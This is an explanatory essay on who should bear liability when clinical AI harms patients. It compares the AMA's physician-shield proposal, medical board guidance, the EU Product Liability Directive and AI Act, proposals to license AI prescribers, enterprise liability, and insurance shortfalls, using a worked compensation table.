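In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities for preventing harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its main argument, that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when other people control much of how the tool is built and used. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the brief also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can oblige a hospital or medical practice to reimburse the vendor for a lawsuit over the vendor's own software.

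In its November 2026 policy, the AMA calls for new state and federal laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, health insurers and vendors would be liable for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

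The argument for moving liability is that clinicians may have too little control over the harm. The AMA's general principle is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. It gives the example of a program that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to check. Medical Economics quotes a management professor who compares requiring doctors to master such tools alone to "expecting pilots to also design their own aircraft".

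The shield may add less than it seems to, because a careful doctor already has a defence to a negligence claim. It changes the verdict only for a doctor who used the tool as intended and still fell below the standard of care. Intended use depends on the manual, so the shield covers a doctor who accepts a tenfold overdose without looking if the manual asks for no check, but not if it tells users to check every output. The shield would more certainly benefit careful doctors, because a judge could dismiss the claim early instead of leaving them to defend it for years.

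The shield would also not protect a doctor who overrules the AI. In the mock-jury experiments, the radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged fared worst, and the product did not cause that mistake. A law that protects only doctors who follow the software would make agreeing with it even safer. Legislators could avoid this by protecting both decisions, as long as the doctor examined the patient and recorded a reason.

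Nurses, paramedics and pharmacists might be worse off, because the AMA asks for protection for physicians. If a state shielded the physician who approved a dose but not the nurse who gave it, the nurse would be as exposed to liability as a paramedic who follows the order of a physician who has legal immunity. Physicians can also be developers or deployers of AI, as well as end users (AMA, 2024). The two doctors who owned the clinic in Alabama, for example, chose the heart-screening programme and treated patients with it.

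### When the hospital requires the tool

The AMA's argument is strongest when use is compulsory, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over the risk. But a hospital can make a tool compulsory without a written rule, by counting how often each doctor overrides an alert or by scheduling appointments too short for doctors to work without the software. If liability depends on an explicit order, hospitals will call their tools optional, just as software makers call their instructions advice. A better test would be whether staff had to justify refusing a tool or risked discipline for it.

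In *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state damages claims by patients in employer health plans whose insurer refused to cover treatment. Those patients can usually recover only the value of the benefit. A state therefore cannot do everything the AMA asks of insurers unless Congress changes the federal law.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who controls AI agents and answers for them. He said the health system is the responsible party for now, but he took Utah's interest in shared liability as a sign that technology companies may accept some of it (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

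Hospitals generally support making developers monitor how their systems perform, because many systems are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to reviewing generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of risk. Neither hospitals nor device makers concede in these positions that they should pay for harm. Patients' lawyers have fought earlier limits on malpractice suits, and moving liability away from clinicians would remove a defendant who usually has insurance.

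Patients would also need to know that software was involved before they could sue its maker. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* suggests that institutions set a policy on telling patients for each tool, and says that the use of AI will come to light in litigation anyway. That requires a patient to sue, and under a physician shield, a patient who suspects a doctor's mistake might never do so.

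### The medical boards hold the doctor responsible

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, adopted guidance that keeps physicians responsible for how they respond to the recommendations of any AI they choose to use. A physician who follows the AI should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should record the reason.

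Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that the guidance creates a new duty and makes physicians "solely liable" for harm, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. He also said that under federal rules the clinician alone is liable when an algorithm discriminates against a patient, but this overstates the rule. Hospitals and health systems must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce such discrimination, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*.

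The boards' guidance also does less than Ehrenfeld suggested. Boards cannot order anyone to pay damages, and each state decides what conduct to punish. The guidance mainly concerns discipline, and the AMA's policy mainly concerns damages, so a legislature could adopt both. Federal law already separates discipline from damages for doctors in veterans' hospitals. A patient injured by such a doctor's negligence can sue the United States but not the doctor personally, and a state board can still discipline the doctor.

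The best reason to keep discipline is that insurance pays a doctor's damages but cannot replace a lost licence. The risk of losing it gives a doctor a strong motive to look at the patient before accepting the program's answer, but this helps only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree. The guidance refers to a physician who "chooses" to use AI, which describes a doctor who opens a chatbot far better than one whose hospital has built the software into every order.

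### Europe makes the developer easier to sue

The European Union has moved liability towards developers without protecting clinicians. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

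A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and a developer remains liable for defects in updates it controls. This covers one of the situations that led Andreas Matthias to predict a responsibility gap, because the patient need not show that the developer could have foreseen what the machine would learn.

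An AI that gives a wrong answer once in 200 uses may be working as its developer expected, so an injured patient may find it hard to say what the defect is. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2015 case about pacemakers. It held that when a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a patient can treat every one of them as defective without showing that their own would have failed. On that reasoning, a patient could argue that a program is defective by comparing its error rate with those of rival programs. A patient injured by a program with a normal error rate would probably recover nothing from its developer.

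The directive also makes proof easier. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
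- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving the case, they have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to disprove it. In Europe, Erin Ralph, who wanted to see Acclarent's files before suing in Texas, would still have had to sue first. But the company would then have had to open its files or face a presumption that its system was defective.

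A developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a nurse, contributed to the harm. It cannot limit its liability by contract either, so a $200 cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would have no effect. Suppose a patient in an EU country has €1 million in damages, and the developer is 40 per cent responsible and the hospital 60 per cent. The patient can collect the full €1 million from the developer, which must then pursue the hospital for its share under national law. In Texas, a developer with the same share would pay only 40 per cent.

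Patients in the EU can still sue a careless doctor or hospital under national law, but the directive weakens the incentive to sue the clinician instead of the developer. Lawton and colleagues described that incentive in England, which is outside the EU and so does not benefit from the directive.

Developers have two defences that could still make some claims against them difficult. The first applies when the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict it in some circumstances. The second is that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a wrong dose on a screen is also only information. That argument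 should fail, because the software's purpose is to produce such information and the directive's preamble expressly brings AI systems within the rules.

The change will take years to reach most hospitals. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the country's 1989 product-liability act. The older rules still govern software that reached the market before the deadline, unless a substantial modification makes it a new product. A directive binds governments, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on it directly against a company.

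### What Europe asks of hospitals

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a careless act caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for supervising an AI badly must therefore rely on national law.

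The EU's AI Act gives an injured patient a standard to cite. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, had been the designated overseer in a European hospital, the hospital would have had to give him the authority to refuse. A hospital that named an overseer who was untrained or unable to stop the process would be breaking the rule. But the rule also identifies someone to blame, and a tired nurse with all the required training could still become the moral crumple zone, held responsible for the system's failure.

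Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

### Giving the AI its own licence

Utah waived its licensing rules for one company, while the Healthy Technology Act, a bill in the US Congress, would change the federal definition of a prescriber. It would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state statute authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, after an earlier version in 2023. The House referred it to a committee, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

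The bill's main advantage is that, with an AI as the legal prescriber, the pharmacist and the patient would know that no doctor had made the decision. Under the Utah agreement, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never read it. The bill might also help people who have no doctor to ask.

The Healthy Technology Act does not deal with liability. An injured patient would face the same obstacles as with other software, since an AI is not an employee and not every court treats a program as a product. A state that authorised an AI prescriber could solve this by making the company answer for each prescription as if a doctor on its staff had written it, but the bill would not require any state to do so.

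The AMA opposes any arrangement in which software counts as a doctor. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI", and its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Doctors have a financial interest in this distinction, but it also has a practical basis, since licensing requires a person whom a board can question and punish.

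In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. An AI would have to pass tests, stay within a defined scope and work under supervision before working alone. The licence could also set financial conditions, such as a minimum level of insurance. Its main advantage over a doctor's licence is that a board could suspend it and stop every copy of the AI at once.

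Suspending a program that thousands of patients use to renew heart drugs could leave them without treatment, so a board might hesitate to do so. Each update also produces a version that the board has not examined. Retesting every update would delay safety fixes, but without any retesting the licence would soon be based on a version no longer in use.

Existing boards may also be poor judges of a competitor. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that such a board was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. A medical board that refused to license an AI could face the same antitrust challenge.

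### Making the hospital pay

Another proposal is enterprise liability, which makes a hospital or health system liable for all negligence in the care it provides. Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, law professors at Michigan and Harvard, argued for it in a 2024 article on medical AI. A program that works well in one hospital can fail in another that has different patients and equipment. Only the hospital can test the program on its own patients, so it should be liable if it doesn't. If a developer withholds the information a hospital needs to monitor the program, Price and Cohen would move liability to the developer.

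French courts apply a similar rule to defective equipment, making public hospitals pay for the harm it causes even when the staff did nothing wrong. The Court of Justice accepted the rule in 2011, as long as the hospital could still pursue the manufacturer. The case concerned a 13-year-old boy who was burned during an operation in Besançon in 2000 because the temperature control on a heated mattress failed. The patient can claim from one defendant that is easy to find, and the hospital, which has lawyers and a contract, can try to recover the money from the supplier.

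Even under enterprise liability, a patient who must prove negligence loses if every member of staff reasonably trusted the program. A court could fill this gap by judging the program's instruction as if a clinician had given it. A sepsis alert that no reasonable doctor would have acted on, given what the record showed, would then count as the hospital's negligence. This approach works for instructions that doctors also give, but less well for predictions that no doctor could make.

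The cost would fall hardest on small hospitals, which have the least power to negotiate with suppliers and the fewest staff to test software. Some would stop using useful tools. Others would write stricter rules for their clinicians, because an organisation that pays for every mistake wants to control how they work. Doctors raised their fear of such control in 1993, when the Clinton administration considered enterprise liability for its health reform. Physicians' groups opposed it, and the plan that went to Congress kept only a demonstration project.

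That history is in some tension with the AMA's present request. The AMA wants hospitals to pay for harm when they make a tool compulsory, and doctors to keep their independence when the tool is optional. It said in its comments on the White House's AI action plan that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. A hospital that paid for all harm from AI-guided care could ease that worry, but it would probably also decide which AI its doctors may use.

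### When the payer has no money

A liability rule helps the patient only if someone can pay. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, collapsed in 2010. Its insurance policy covered only harm to patients in France. A German patient sued the insurer, and in 2020 the Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to her case.

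Insurance is a particular problem for software because one mistake can reach many patients at once, whereas a careless doctor injures patients one at a time and other doctors carry separate policies. If a program gives a wrong dose to 200 people and each has $1 million in damages, the claims total $200 million. A $10 million policy, which might look adequate for a small company, would pay each patient $50,000. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

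This example shows how much the design of a liability shield matters. A hospital doctor uses a dosing program as its developer intended, and a patient suffers harm valued at $1 million. A jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the developer and 40 per cent on the doctor, and each is liable only for their own share. The developer is bankrupt, and earlier claims have used up all but $100,000 of its insurance.

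| Rule | Patient collects if the hospital required the program | Patient collects if the doctor chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Shield for the doctor, which also ends the hospital's liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The same shield, with the hospital liable for tools it requires | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital liable for all AI-guided care | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

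The third row is close to the AMA's plan if "responsible" means the hospital must also cover what the developer cannot pay. Under that plan, the patient's compensation depends on whether the tool was compulsory, which the patient could not have known or influenced. The shield creates the gap in the second row by removing the hospital's vicarious liability as well as the doctor's own liability. A legislature could prevent that by protecting the doctor from personal suits while leaving the employer liable, as federal law does for veterans' hospitals. The patient would then collect the same $500,000 as without a shield.

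The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from civil liability when a professional such as a doctor uses their product, provided they publish specified information about the model. Her reasoning resembles that of the learned intermediary rule. If Congress passed the bill and a state passed only the physician shield, the patient in the example could lose the last $100,000 as well.

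In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and created a programme that compensates injured people without proof of fault. It later funded the programme with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A similar levy on clinical AI could be expensive. If one prescription renewal in 100,000 caused a serious injury and the average award were $500,000, the levy would have to be $5 per renewal, more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. A flat levy would also charge developers of safe and dangerous programs the same amount per use, so the rate would have to rise with each product's record of claims.
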